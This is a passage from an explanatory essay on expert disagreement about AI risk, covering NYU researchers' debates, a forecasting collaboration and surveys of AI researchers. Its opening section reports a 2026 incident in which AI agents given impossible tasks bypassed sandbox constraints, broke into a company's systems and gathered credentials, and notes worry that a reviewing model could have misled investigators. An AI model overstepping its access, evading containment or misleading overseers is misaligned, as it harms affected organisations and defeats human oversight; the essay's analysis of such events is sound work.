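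As agents become more capable, security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents, according to researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The July break-in can fairly be called "totally preventable", but it is doubtful that future break-ins will be.

The security adviser Ben Bernstein combined the two explanations in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. He said the researchers had essentially triggered the incident by assigning impossible tasks, and the agents bypassed the constraints "instead of gracefully failing". OpenAI is working on both problems by building more isolated sandboxes and training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

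### Whether the agents were seeking power

LeCun said in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that this incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with those of six months earlier, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

Some evidence supports Cotra's concern. OpenAI reported that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. Nobody had told the agents to pursue these instrumental subgoals, which are the kind Bowman predicted in 2022.

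But the agents showed little sign of wanting lasting control. Some risked failing their own tasks or crashed their own runs so that the others could learn something, which is the opposite of self-preservation. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, the ones the investigators quote simply waited or told the others that a credential no longer worked. Cotra's percentage is an impression, and it is hard to say what would count as halfway. LeCun is right that these agents were nowhere near able to control humanity. But they had taken over part of a company's systems in pursuit of a test score, and his remark gives no reason to expect more capable agents to stop there.

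### What each reading implies for policy

If LeCun is right about the cause, the remedy is better security in the laboratories. He wants to exempt research and development from regulation, but his diagnosis is a reason to regulate it unless companies can be relied on to fix their own sandboxes, and he thinks many of them do not understand cybersecurity.

Marcus's recall has the same gap. About 95% of the agents came from a model that was never on the market, so withdrawing products would have left most of the attackers running. The recall would protect the public from similar agents outside the laboratory, but those agents normally run with more safeguards. In later tests on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standard software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems. Even that reduction may not be enough at scale. If an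 agent attempted a break-in once in 100 runs without those additions and once in 10,000 with them, a million runs a day with the additions would still produce 100 attempts. The real rate is probably much lower, because ordinary users rarely assign impossible hacking tasks.

The proposal Marcus made on PBS in August fits the July incident better. He wanted binding standards for sandboxes and monitoring, updated as the technology changes, as in finance, and criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm. Such standards could cover testing as well as products. But the threat of prosecution might make companies slower to report their failures, which would be a serious drawback when outsiders rely on those reports.

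Outsiders still know little about how the agents came to behave this way. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behavior arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work, because their agreement with the company excluded both questions. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They were not confident they would have noticed if it had deliberately misled them. METR has called for independent investigations that trace such behavior to its causes in training and check whether a developer's remedies address them, according to The Decoder. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Without one, the public has to take OpenAI's word that its agents have become more trustworthy as well as better contained.

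## Whether sharing a university led to an exchange of ideas

LeCun, Marcus and Bowman all worked for NYU, but that alone doesn't show that any of them listened to the others. Several kinds of evidence would:

- public events at which people on both sides spoke;
- joint papers, above all on the question that divided the authors;
- students who worked with people on both sides;
- replies that state the other person's argument in a form that person would accept;
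- changes of mind that somebody credits to a colleague.

Speaking at the same event is weak evidence that people exchanged ideas, since they can give prepared talks and leave. A change of mind is the best evidence, but an exchange can happen without one, because people who listen carefully often keep their opinions.

### Events at NYU from 2016 to 2023

In January 2016 LeCun and several NYU colleagues organized a two-day symposium on the future of AI. It brought together researchers from universities and industry (Dhar, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*). The speakers disagreed about whether and when human-level AI would arrive (Tegmark 2016, *The Future of AI*). Demis Hassabis of DeepMind hoped for major progress within decades, while Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought human-level AI might be a long way off. Hassabis and Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, both urged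 developers to agree on practices that would minimize the risks.

That October, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness and the university's Center for Bioethics ran a conference with much more discussion of risk. According to the program, NYU (2016), LeCun gave a talk called "Should We Fear Future AI Systems?" in a session with Nick Bostrom that Chalmers chaired. The next morning, Stuart Russell argued that the field should reorient toward provably beneficial AI, and he promised to consider the arguments of people who saw no need for this. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it is pointless to discuss who will control AGI until somebody has solved alignment. Marcus sat on the closing panel with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk.

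Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, gave a fair reply to Bostrom in his talk at the conference. He accepted several of Bostrom's premises and tried to show that they led to a less frightening conclusion. Bostrom holds that nobody can write a complex final goal directly into a machine, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its goal is. Petersen argued that it would therefore have to reason about its goals. Bostrom also thinks that software minds could copy themselves and swap memories. Petersen argued that such a mind would not sharply distinguish its own goals from those of others, and would tend to become impartial. The argument's weak point is that people cannot swap memories with a machine, so a superintelligence might be impartial among machines and still indifferent to humans.

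This conference came closer than the other NYU events to a real meeting of the two sides on risk. But LeCun shared a two-hour session with two other speakers, which left each of them 40 minutes at most, and Russell and Yudkowsky spoke on a different day. NYU hosted the conference and one of the skeptics worked there, but most of the speakers who were worried about risk, including Bostrom, Russell, Yudkowsky and Tallinn, were visitors.

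The next two events featured NYU's own researchers but covered other subjects. The 2017 debate between LeCun and Marcus was about innate machinery. On March 24, 2023, LeCun, Chalmers and four others debated whether language models need sensory grounding, a connection between words and what a system sees, hears or touches. The others were Jacob Browning, who had written with LeCun the year before, Brenden Lake of NYU, Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University and Google. The debate opened a weekend conference whose organizers chose to focus on cognition "rather than on topics in AI ethics and safety", according to NYU's *The Philosophy of Deep Learning*.

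| Date | NYU event | Skeptics taking part | People worried about advanced AI | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 11–12, 2016 | Symposium on the future of AI | LeCun (organizer) | Hassabis and Schmidt urged care about risks | Progress in AI and its effects on society |
| October 14–15, 2016 | Conference on the ethics of AI | LeCun, Marcus | Bostrom, Russell, Yudkowsky, Tegmark, Tallinn | Risk, ethics and the moral status of machines |
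| October 5, 2017 | Debate on innate machinery | LeCun, Marcus | Chalmers (moderator) | How much a machine needs built in |
| March 24, 2023 | Debate on sensory grounding | LeCun | Chalmers | Whether language models understand |

The 2023 events look like a missed opportunity. The pause letter came out the same month, and Chalmers signed the extinction statement two months later. A conference panel that weekend also included Robert Long of the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement. Grounding matters to the argument about risk because LLMs seem less worrying if a system that knows only text cannot understand the world, and Bowman's forecast becomes more plausible if it can. But neither answer settles what goals a capable machine would have or whether people could correct it.

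The choice of subject probably reflects what the organizers study. The Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness also held a debate about unconscious perception and a conference on animal consciousness in 2017, according to an NYU listing. When it took up risk in 2016, it partnered with the Center for Bioethics, according to NYU's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

### What LeCun and Marcus already thought in 2015

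LeCun and Marcus had discussed risk together before any of these events, though not at NYU. They sat on a panel at a large machine learning conference in December 2015, and *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) reported their answers. LeCun thought AGI was too distant to be worth much discussion. He said that machines would lack the drives that make people harm one another, and that he saw no reason to give them an instinct for self-preservation. Marcus answered that people had to prepare for "better AI" as well as for AGI, because problems of security and risk had already appeared.

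Both men were still making these arguments in 2023, LeCun in his interview with The Hub and Marcus in his essay on AI risk. In the meantime, LeCun had shared a session with Bostrom and argued with Russell at length on Facebook. He later changed his forecast, saying that human-level AI might be five to ten years away, but his opinion of the danger stayed much the same. This suggests that his opinion never depended mainly on AGI being far off.

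Marcus had also met people worried about AI risk by 2015, when he organized a session on the future of AI with Bostrom, Tallinn, Tegmark and Murray Shanahan at a gathering of scientists, according to Huffington Post's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015* (2015). When he raised his p(doom) ten years later, he gave Elon Musk's behavior as the reason. Bowman wrote that people in effective altruism had drawn his attention to some ideas about AI risk. Both men therefore named influences from outside the university.

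### Shared laboratories, papers and students

LeCun and Bowman had ties to the same NYU laboratory, CILVR. The researcher He He also belongs to it. The NYU Alignment Research Group says it overlaps and works closely with CILVR, the Machine Learning for Language group, the Center for Data Science and the linguistics department.

In practice, lab membership does not commit anyone to a joint project. Bowman noted in the founding post hosted by NYU that university labs are little more than labels. Members of a shared lab appear on one list and have seminars to attend together, and students can more easily work with more than one professor. Members do not have to be present, and Bowman still lists CILVR on his homepage years into his leave.

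Joint papers between members of the alignment group and LeCun, Marcus, Cho or Davis would be only modest evidence of an exchange about risk. Two people can write a paper on training methods together without discussing extinction. AI papers also often have many authors, some of whom may have contributed little. Bowman told Potts about a well-known paper on probing, which means training a small network on the internal states of a larger one to find out what the larger one is doing. When two colleagues suggested the idea to him, he thought it had little to do with their project and told them to pursue it in their own time. He became roughly the eleventh of its thirteen authors.

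A paper about the disagreement, written jointly by people on opposite sides of it, would be better evidence of an exchange. For their best-known joint writing, the NYU skeptics chose co-authors who broadly agreed with them. LeCun wrote about the limits of language with Browning, and Marcus wrote *Rebooting AI* with Davis.

Bowman also drew on Davis's work without writing with him. Bowman and his collaborators made the Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles that Davis had helped to design, one of the nine tasks in GLUE, a benchmark for language systems. Bowman told Potts that the puzzles were so hard that some early papers left them out, including the one that introduced BERT. Better-trained versions of similar systems began to solve them soon afterward. Bowman's underclaiming paper later cited such results as evidence against the field's critics, who included Davis, but this exchange was about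 the systems' capabilities rather than their dangers.

A few students and young researchers also carried ideas between institutions. Ethan Perez, who studied at NYU and then joined Anthropic, led the Inverse Scaling Prize, which began as a small project among NYU collaborators. Bowman took no new students during his leave, so he had fewer chances to share a student with a skeptic.

### Arguments that got somewhere

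Bowman had productive public disagreements with two researchers outside NYU. In the fall of 2022, he argued on Twitter that language models could handle negation, and Potts argued that they couldn't. They eventually worked out that Bowman had been giving the models short, natural stories to continue, while Potts had been giving them the kind of reasoning problems a linguist would write. Both were right, because the models did well on the stories and badly on the problems.

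Bowman also had what he called "many, many public arguments" with Douwe Kiela, who led Dynabench, a platform where people look for questions that fool a model. Bowman decided that they were really arguing about what the platform should display most prominently. He disliked test scores built from trick questions, but he liked another figure that Dynabench calculated, the number of attempts a person needs to make a model fail.

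These arguments narrowed because the participants could experiment on an existing model. LeCun and Marcus also narrowed their disagreement before their 2017 debate, when LeCun accepted Marcus's list of points of agreement. By 2018 they were trading insults on Twitter, and experiments could not settle much of their later quarrel because it was about who deserved credit.

### How academics received the safety argument

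When Bowman posted a draft of his underclaiming paper in 2021, he said that a large majority of active NLP researchers seemed unaware of the arguments about AI risk, or unaware that they were relevant to language models. This was his impression from a few conversations at conferences.

In a later forum comment, Bowman wrote that academics were "increasingly turned off by clumsy, arrogant presentations" of the case for concern, and he called this one of the biggest obstacles to discussing safety in universities. He was responding to a proposal for more organizations that recruit established researchers into alignment, an approach he thought was risky and needed a lot of oversight.

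Academics and company researchers were also studying different models. Academics relied on models small enough to run on a university's computers, as well as the outdated ones Bowman had already complained about. In the founding post, he proposed spending ten minutes with OpenAI's newest model as a remedy, which would be enough to refute the crudest claims but not to show that the model was dangerous.

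By February 2023 he was describing a "really, really loud public fight" that had little to do with what most people on either side were working on. He feared a split between researchers convinced that models work and those convinced that they don't. Besides staying in touch with people who studied present harms, he wanted the alignment group to build ties with mainstream NLP and with people who already called their work alignment research, at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and at several nonprofits.

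### A deliberate attempt to settle the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, tried to organize the kind of exchange of ideas that might happen by chance at a university. In April and May 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published its report in 2024.

FRI recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical. It found the worried participants, all specialists in relevant fields, through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and the other two were specialists. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls.

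Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. The definition is narrower than the usual one because it leaves out a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control. The median answers were as follows:

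| | Skeptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of AI that beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

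Severe harm meant extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being.

The worried group's median estimate fell by five percentage points, only partly because of the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement.

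The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with an answer due by 2030 that would change people's estimates. A simple rule limits how much any crux can do. If C is the event in question, a consistent person's estimate today must satisfy

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe if C) + P(not C) × P(catastrophe if not C)

In one of the report's illustrations, a worried participant starts at 25% and gives C a 20% chance. The estimate drops to 6.2% if C happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25%. The expected change from a question can therefore be large only if an answer that would move people a lot is reasonably likely.

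The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organization would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the other group would be reassured if it was no. But for a typical pair with one person from each group, learning the answer should on average narrow the gap only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. The near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities were even weaker cruxes.

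Rosenberg and colleagues traced the disagreement between the groups mainly to different expectations about how soon AI would far surpass people in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. The NYU dispute concerns the same four questions. LeCun is optimistic about the pace of progress, the goals of machines and the response of engineers, while Marcus has stressed how hard it would be to kill everybody.

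The skeptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. In the founding post, Bowman borrows a similar comparison from Russell, about how badly chimpanzees have done as the second most capable species. The worried participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the skeptics wanted real demonstrations of danger.

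The following calculation, which is not FRI's, shows how much this last difference can matter. Suppose that catastrophe requires six steps, about as many as Bowman's argument has. Someone who gives each step a 76% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up at about 19%, while someone who gives each step 33% ends up at about 0.13%. Neither 76% nor 33% looks extreme for a single step, but the totals differ by a factor of about 150. The calculation assumes only one route to disaster, and adding others would raise both totals.

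The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was at least partly the kind of real-world evidence the skeptics had asked for, but it did not change LeCun's opinion.

The study had only 22 participants, whom FRI picked because they disagreed strongly, so it may overstate how stubborn researchers in general are. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a later version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle refers only to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, while the 2024 subtitle referred to its "potential and pitfalls".

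### Why sharing a university made so little difference

Timing explains much of the lack of exchange between the two sides. Bowman began to set out his concerns about risk in 2021, after Marcus had left the regular faculty, and went on leave the next year. He seems to have expected to return. In the February 2023 interview, he told Potts that he would talk more with people working on AI governance "as I'm ending my sabbatical". An older version of his NYU page lists his leave as lasting "through at least 2025", and it has continued since. As a result, Bowman was rarely at NYU to bring the two sides together, as he had meant to do.

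Separate departments explain less, since Marcus and LeCun had the best-documented argument at the university, and philosophers organized it.

Social media made the campus less important, because LeCun could argue with Russell in California as easily as with someone down the hall. The 2019 Facebook thread discussed risk in more depth than either NYU debate, both of which were about other subjects, and Bowman and Potts resolved their disagreement about negation partly on Twitter. But arguing in front of followers also encourages insults, as the quarrel between LeCun and Marcus shows.

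The FRI study suggests that more contact might not have changed many minds. The median worried participant spent about 30 hours on the project, and the median skeptic about 80. FRI quoted participants anonymously, so they had less to lose by changing their minds than LeCun or Marcus. If their views changed so little under those conditions, a few evening debates at NYU could hardly have done more. The study does not explain why the university arranged so few events on the subject.

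FRI also found that, for both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. LeCun's daily colleagues were mostly at Meta and Bowman's were at Anthropic, so the people best placed to influence either man probably worked for his company.

All of this evidence comes from public records, so private conversations may have taken place that it does not include. People in the same laboratory talk at seminars and over lunch, often without keeping a record. Bowman's first major benchmark, the set of 500,000 sentence pairs, began with an offhand remark in a meeting with his advisers at Stanford. Years later, neither he nor Potts could remember who had made it.

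## What surveys of AI researchers found

The views of three well-known professors at one university are a poor guide to what researchers in general think. In the spring of 2022, a few months before he founded the alignment group, Bowman and ten colleagues surveyed people who work on NLP. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) reports the results. AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers more broadly four times since 2016.

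### The NLP Community Metasurvey

The team surveyed active researchers, defined as people with at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. About 6,300 people qualified, and 327 of them, or 5%, completed the survey. The team wrote to the ACL's mailing list, posted on Twitter and in Slack channels, handed out stickers at a conference in Dublin, sent personal invitations to senior authors, and gave $10 to charity for each response.

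This informal recruitment affected who answered. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but 35% of the ACL's members, while China accounted for 3% of respondents and 9% of members. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

Respondents read a series of statements and agreed or disagreed with each, fully or weakly. There was no neutral option, but they could decline to take a side, and the percentages leave out those who did. Four statements concerned AGI and large risks:

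- Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers (58% agreed).
- Recent work on large models is a significant step toward AGI (57%).
- Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did (73%).
- Decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" (36%).

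The 36% who agreed called a catastrophe plausible, which does not mean they expected one. "Plausible" could mean a 1% chance to one person and 30% to another. Nor did they have to think AI could kill everybody, since a nuclear war probably would not. Some respondents said they would have agreed with a less extreme comparison, so Michael and colleagues thought the figure understated how many researchers were seriously concerned. Others objected that AI systems do not really make decisions, because people choose their data, design and use.

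Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) agreed more often than average. Michael and colleagues suggested that these groups might be more pessimistic about technology's future because it already harms them disproportionately. If so, the same people may worry about both present harms and catastrophe more often than the public dispute between the two camps suggests.

The survey also shows that capability skepticism and risk skepticism are separate. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Even if all of them also thought a catastrophe plausible, about 19% of respondents thought so without agreeing about scaling. At least 21% saw recent progress as a step toward AGI but did not find a catastrophe plausible. Both figures are slightly imprecise because a few people skipped each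 statement.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

The survey has "meta" in its name because respondents also predicted what percentage of their colleagues would agree with each statement, choosing from five ranges such as 20–40%. Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges and compared the result with the actual answers.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
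|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some real sense | 51% | 49% |
| Tests that use only text can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | About 48% |

Respondents predicted fairly accurately that their colleagues would be split on AGI. Their predictions were furthest off about scaling, and Michael and colleagues thought the popular discussion of ever-larger models might not reflect what most of the field believed. Respondents who were completely sure of their predictions missed by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 points for those who were only slightly sure.

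The mistake about scaling also affected how the field saw Marcus. About half of respondents (51%) agreed with him that strong built-in assumptions designed by experts, such as symbolic systems, would be necessary to solve some important problems. Respondents thought that only a clear minority held this view, and they underestimated support for it and similar views by 12 to 19 points.

Some of these errors may be smaller than they look, because the ranges were coarse and respondents may have been predicting the views of the whole field, only 5% of which answered. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 30 points.

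### The authors' stake in the answers

Bowman had a stake in the results. He had circulated his underclaiming paper the previous October, and he wanted NLP researchers to take catastrophic risk seriously. The team came up with the questions and voted on which to keep. Including a question about nuclear-scale catastrophe gave the idea some standing in the field. The team also recruited part of the sample through its social networks. Michael and colleagues went a little beyond reporting when they wrote that the 36% suggested a need for deeper discussion of such risks.

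But the results did not especially suit Bowman. Nearly two-thirds of those who took a side did not find a catastrophe plausible. The charity donations are also a weak sign that the sample was mixed. About a quarter of those who chose a charity picked the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, is a prominent critic of extinction talk. The authors' stake is a good reason to distrust the choice of questions and the exact percentages, but it does not explain why so few respondents believed in scaling.

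### The AI Impacts surveys of 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts recruits more systematically. For its 2023 survey, Katja Grace and her colleagues wrote to every author they could reach from six leading AI conferences and journals. They described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paid people to answer. They repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

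In the most quoted question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2023 median and mean below come from a comparison in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
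| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median probability of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2047 | 2042 |

High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The median probability doubled between the two surveys, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% if a few percent of them change their answers by that amount. Researchers probably became more worried, though not twice as worried.

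Individual answers vary widely. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that they ranged from 0% to 100% in 2023. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported in the journal version of the 2023 results that 59% of those who expected more bad than good from AI still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

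People who quote the survey often leave out the second half of the question, which covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Aaron Scher of MIRI told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" (*The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). A researcher could answer 10% while thinking mostly of a future in which people survive.

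### How much the wording changes the answer

Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions of the extinction question. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, one version asked about future AI advances in general, one added a 100-year limit, and one asked about people's inability to control advanced AI systems. The median answer was 5% for the first two versions and 10% for the version about control.

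Those answers cannot all be right, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy humanity, and it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Respondents were assigned to groups at random, so the wording probably caused the difference. Naming a particular route to disaster may make the disaster easier to imagine. We can therefore learn little from a difference between 5% and 10%, whether between two wordings or between two years.

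The forecast dates are inconsistent in the same way, but by a larger margin. In 2024 the median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the median answer was 2098. Because occupations consist of tasks, one would expect the two dates to be similar. The researchers who ran the survey said they did not know why the gap was so wide.

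Other groups define catastrophe differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if little was done. The study counted a loss of more than $100 billion or a million deaths as catastrophic, which helps explain why its results sound far more alarming than AI Impacts' figures.

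### Who answers, and what they know

A response rate of 10% leaves room for a large error. The share of all the invited researchers who would give at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment is roughly

0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × *x*

where *x* is the share among those who did not reply. If *x* is also 51%, the survey is right. If it is only 5%, the true share is just under 10%. The arithmetic alone cannot exclude either.

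AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think the error is much smaller than that. The invitation did not mention risk, so most people could not have based their decision to respond on their opinions about it. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few people quit because of the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everybody else, 5%, so a group of people already worried about AI cannot have produced the result.

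These are good answers to the charge of bias, and a less careful method can badly skew the results. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the organizers asked the audience nearly the same question AI Impacts had asked. The median answer was about 50%, ten times the 2023 figure. The wording differed slightly and the Harvard poll came more than two years later, but most of the gap probably arose because people who attend such events are already worried.

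Some bias remains. Women were about a third less likely than average to answer the 2023 survey. In 2024, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from. AI Impacts also has ties to the AI safety community, as its FAQ acknowledges.

The best defense of the survey is that people who have hardly considered the question give the same median as everyone else. This is also its main weakness, because it suggests that the headline figure owes little to specialist knowledge. Publishing a paper on image recognition does not teach anyone how to predict what governments and companies will do with AI in 2060. AI researchers have sharply revised their forecasts even about progress in their own field. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022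 survey, and 2047 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT.

AI Impacts accepts that there is little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable, but argues that they refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. The surveys support that claim. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that some of the 50 Nordic researchers and experts polled by a Swedish newspaper declined to give a number because they thought too little was known. A survey that turns every answer into a percentage does not capture that view.

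### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the 2023 adversarial collaboration, also asks a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for predictions that it can later check. These cover political danger as well as deaths. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts see a roughly 25% chance that two of eight large democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Such an outcome is closer to Bowman's fear of stable totalitarian states, and to Marcus's fear of technocracy combined with oligarchy, than to a machine takeover.

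Careful forecasters can also cause confusion with their wording. FRI had asked the experts to predict what share of panelists would say in 2030 that rapid progress best described the state of AI. The average prediction was 23%, but FRI first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after criticism in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. An expert could be certain that rapid progress will not happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to say it did.

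### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least worried. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarizes his results as a split between two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

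Learning the arguments might not make skeptics worry more. People who find the subject silly have little reason to read about it, so the skepticism may come before the ignorance. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration learned the arguments well enough to summarize them and still put the risk at about 0.1%. LeCun, another skeptic, knew about instrumental subgoals, since he argued with Russell about them in 2019.

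Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain more about the views of the many researchers who have never taken part in such a debate. Field's results fit Bowman's impression in 2021 that most of his NLP colleagues did not know the arguments or see their relevance.

### Doubts about scaling and doubts about danger

Most researchers who have answered questions about scaling agree with LeCun and Marcus that it will not be enough for AGI. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The answers predate the mathematics and agent results of 2026, so by Bowman's rule nobody should assume researchers would say the same now.

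A small poll suggests opinion has since become more divided. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in early October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 52% thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. More than a fifth thought AGI already existed.

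About 64% of respondents to the poll also found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Since 52% and 64% add up to more than 100%, at least 16% must have thought both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that such a system could soon be a major risk. The sample is too small to represent the field, but the results are consistent with the NLP survey in showing that people who doubt current methods do not necessarily feel safe.

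Respondents to AI Impacts' survey also worried about AI risks other than extinction. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 83% thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said so about powerful AI with badly set goals. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, just 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, because someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud this year.

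### Where LeCun, Marcus and Bowman stand

Most surveyed researchers agree with LeCun on scaling, but he has expected human-level AI sooner than the typical researcher. In an October 2024 post on X, listed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), he recalled having said that it would take "several years if not a decade", which points to the mid-2030s at the latest. Two months later, AI Impacts' respondents gave a median of 2042, though for a stricter standard.

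The median estimate of the danger in 2024 was 10%, at least 1,000 times LeCun's. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists his as below 0.01%, and Field describes it as effectively zero. Some researchers answered 0%, but his statement that the risk is negligible does not represent the profession. His main fear is more widely shared. In a remark quoted by TVW, he called "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger because AI will mediate what people read and hear. Manipulation of public opinion was also near the top of the researchers' list of concerns.

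Marcus is probably the closest of the three to the typical researcher. He doubts that scaling is enough, as most do, and his main worries in 2023 were misinformation and criminals with powerful tools. About 70% of the 2024 respondents had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups getting such tools. His 3% estimate for extinction is below their median of 10%, but his estimate covered only extinction, so the true difference may be small. He is less typical on timing. In 2023 he told the Senate that AGI was perhaps 50 years away, about 26 years later than researchers' median date that year for high-level machine intelligence. He also took a side on the pace of AI progress by signing the pause letter, while researchers were evenly divided. In 2024, 34% of respondents thought slower progress over the next five years would be best, 34% preferred faster progress and 29% preferred the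 current speed.

When Bowman wrote his founding post, he was in the minority in his field. He considered a catastrophe plausible, and 36% of the NLP researchers in his survey agreed. He also thought human-like AI might be only about a decade away, while the median AI researcher did not expect high-level machine intelligence until 2059, though his definition excluded robotics. By the end of 2024, half of AI Impacts' respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. They came from a different population and answered a different question, so their answers do not prove that NLP researchers had come to agree with Bowman. Of the AI Impacts respondents, 72% wanted more or much more AI safety research, which Bowman had been asking his colleagues to do.

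## How the press used the skeptics to represent expert opinion

Most people learn what experts think about AI from the few people journalists quote, not from surveys of researchers. Since 2023, LeCun has regularly appeared in the press as the expert who isn't worried. Surveys suggest that most researchers think the danger is much greater than he does, so readers' picture of expert opinion depends on how reporters described him and whom they quoted alongside him.

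### Two worried godfathers and one calm one

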